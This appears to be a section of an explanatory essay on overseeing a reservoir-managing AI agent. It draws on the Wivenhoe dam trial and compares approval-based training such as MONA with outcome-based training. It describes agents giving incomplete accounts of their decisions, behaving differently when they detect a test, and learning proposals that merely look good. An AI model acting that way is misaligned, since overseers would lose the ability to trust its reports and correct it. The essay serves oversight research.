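A review that relies on the agent's own explanation is only as good as that explanation. The Wivenhoe trial shows how to check an explanation against records. Three of the engineers explained in court how they had understood the manual, but the judge was not persuaded that they had understood it that way during the flood, and one accepted that he couldn't remember. The dam's records were more informative. The defence had argued that the actual lake level determined which strategy to follow. Yet the engineers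 kept acting as if the strategy that kept bridges open still applied after the lake passed the highest level allowed for it at 8 a.m. on 8 January.

An overseer can compare an agent's stated rule with its actions in the same way, using gate and river gauge logs that the agent can't edit. With an agent, the overseer can also rerun the decision. If the agent explains that it held water back because the forecast showed little risk, the overseer can raise the forecast risk to 60%, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether the agent releases water. If it still holds the water back, the explanation is at best incomplete. An agent might behave differently if it can tell it is being tested, so the altered inputs should look like those from an ordinary night.

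### Rewarding approval instead of results

Developers can also train the agent on reviewers' verdicts. In outcome-based training, the reward for an action depends on what happens afterwards, whereas in approval-based training an overseer rates the action in advance and later results don't change the rating. Google DeepMind researchers proposed one approval-based method in 2025, MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval). The agent gets its immediate reward plus the overseer's rating of how useful the action looks for the future, but no credit for what happens later.

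Training on approval is less noisy than training on results. In the earlier training example, results pushed the reservoir agent towards releasing by 1.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 14. If the overseer rates each action by its true expected cost, the push is exactly 1.5 every night. The overseer can also discourage hidden risks before they cause a loss, for example by giving McCoy's options a low rating in a year when they make money.

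The disadvantage is that the agent learns the overseer's mistakes. If the overseer believes the storm risk is 10% when it is really 20%, training pushes the agent towards holding by 0.5 every night, and more training makes the agent more consistently wrong. Training on outcomes would eventually correct that error.

Research on solving math problems offers some support for judging the process. *trajectory-judge* (2026) cites work showing that feedback on each step of a solution trains better checkers than feedback on the final answer alone. Step-level feedback was also necessary for correct reasoning, even when both kinds of feedback led to similar rates of wrong final answers. The benefit could be smaller for a reservoir, because a reader can check a step in a proof by inspecting it, but an overseer may not know the odds that determine how good a gate decision was.

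An agent trained for approval has little reason to pursue a strategy whose benefits the overseer can't foresee, and it may learn to make proposals that merely look good. Training an agent on outcomes can produce strategies that no overseer would think of, including reckless ones that have not failed yet.

An overseer can use pooled results to correct the reviewers' ratings. If storms come on 20% of the nights that reviewers gave a 10% chance of a storm, the reviewers should revise their odds before they rate more actions. Results still influence the agent, but only as averages over many nights, so one lucky or unlucky night has little effect on what it learns.
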